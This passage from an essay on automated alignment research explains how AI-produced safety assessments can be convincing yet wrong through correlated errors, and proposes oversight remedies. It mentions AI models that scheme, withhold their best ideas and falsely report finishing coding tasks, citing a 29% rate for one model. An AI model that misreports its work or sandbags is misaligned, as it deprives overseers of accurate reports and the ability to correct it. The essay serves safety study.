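However, if a flattering but mistaken AI ruins a capability experiment, the company loses time and tries again, whereas it may not get another chance if the AI puts a mistake in a safety assessment. Better methods of evaluation might also arrive too late if companies automate AI development long before they automate biology. Some critics go further and argue that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, because revenue, or the world's production of chips and electricity, will eventually show whether AI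 has become more capable, while people have to rely on their own fallible judgement of whether it is aligned. If they are right, extra effort on alignment could narrow the gap between the two kinds of research without closing it.

Christiano expects AI to help both kinds of research more evenly. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Both views could be right, because alignment research could go much faster than today and still fall behind.

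### A convincing and wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. At each stage of the plan they examine, agents and people produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next, more capable agent is not scheming. The estimate has to be both high and accurate to justify going ahead.

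Producing the answer involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criterion of success, but people can still be good at judging the result. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgements are systematically wrong, so that asking more people doesn't help.

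One such task is deciding how much honesty tests, studies of weaker models or warning signs inside a network show about the new system. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness. The assessment can be wrong because a study is wrong or because people combined sound studies badly.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers wouldn't know to look for. Agents can produce so much research that people have to rush their reviews, and some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Once agents also invent the measurements, a flaw in one measurement will affect all later research that relies on it.

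Other sciences recover from errors like these because later experiments expose them. In alignment research, the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a misaligned AI.

Current models give false accounts of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of cases. But people caught those claims, and the paper relies mostly on argument rather than measurement to predict that future AI errors will escape review more often than human errors. It makes a good case that an AI could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

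### What shared errors change

Suppose a safety assessment depends on 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. If reviewers find and correct nine errors in ten, each claim has a 99.8% chance of being right, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 96%. But if most errors left after training are ones reviewers tend to miss, and they catch only three in ten, the chance rises only to about 75%.

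A second review that catches nine in ten of the errors the first one missed would raise the 96% to 99.6%. If both reviewers miss the same errors, it stays at 96%. This is a problem for plans that use copies of one AI to check each other, because the copies share their training and many of their weaknesses.

Shared errors can raise the chance that every claim is right. If each of the 20 claims is 98% likely to be right, and they are all right or all wrong together, the chance that all are right is 98%, compared with 67% if their errors are independent. Shared errors do the most harm when people treat many studies as independent support for one conclusion.

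Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. With invented numbers, suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if it is not. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would be 3<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose that even after reading them, people should give a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are not evidence either way. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times as high as if the papers were independent.

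This can happen even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake. The connection may be hard to see, because a group of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them appear to. The connection can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

### The proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues do not think training on people's approval is enough, because approval is not a reliable sign that an answer to one of these tasks is correct. One alternative is to train agents on similar tasks that are easier to score and hope the skill carries over. For instance, developers could teach an agent to design good tests of honesty by training it to predict the results of existing tests. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict a misleading score. Developers would need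 either a good theory of what carries over or some way to judge the harder task.

The other alternative is scalable oversight, which divides the question into smaller ones. Some of these will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, but dividing the work helps if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole. Combining the answers is harder, because existing methods do not adequately handle uncertainties that depend on each other. A debate between AIs, for example, usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment has to weigh overlapping evidence.

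An agent could pick out a few important papers for people to examine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. Its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but the new studies could also preserve a mistake that runs through all the original research.

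They also propose testing review methods on problems that only experts can judge, and on finished research too recent for the agents to have seen. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team used AI to look for them. Like Carlsmith's experiments, these tests would measure how well people check answers that somebody already knows.

### Error without an agent

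A system with no goals would have no reason to deceive the people who asked it for a solution, so they would not need the most demanding kind of check, one that could defeat a clever opponent. They would still have to worry about error, because the argument of Bowkis and colleagues does not depend on anyone intending to mislead. If people train a system on their approval, or ask it for a thousand answers and keep the most convincing, they select for mistakes they can't see, whether or not the system is an agent.

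If people can check an answer thoroughly, as they can with a machine-checked proof of a theorem they stated themselves, they have less need to trust whatever produced it. But an agent with unknown goals might still do harm in other ways while it works. It might also withhold its best ideas, and people couldn't discover this by inspecting the ideas it did provide.

People could thoroughly check only parts of a complete solution to alignment. They might verify its proofs and repeat its experiments, and still have to accept an argument that the results apply to a system more capable than any they had tested. An AI that answers questions without having goals would be most valuable for that argument, because that is where people most need to know that nothing is trying to persuade them. They would still need evidence that the AI was good at such arguments, and they could test it directly only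 on questions with known answers.
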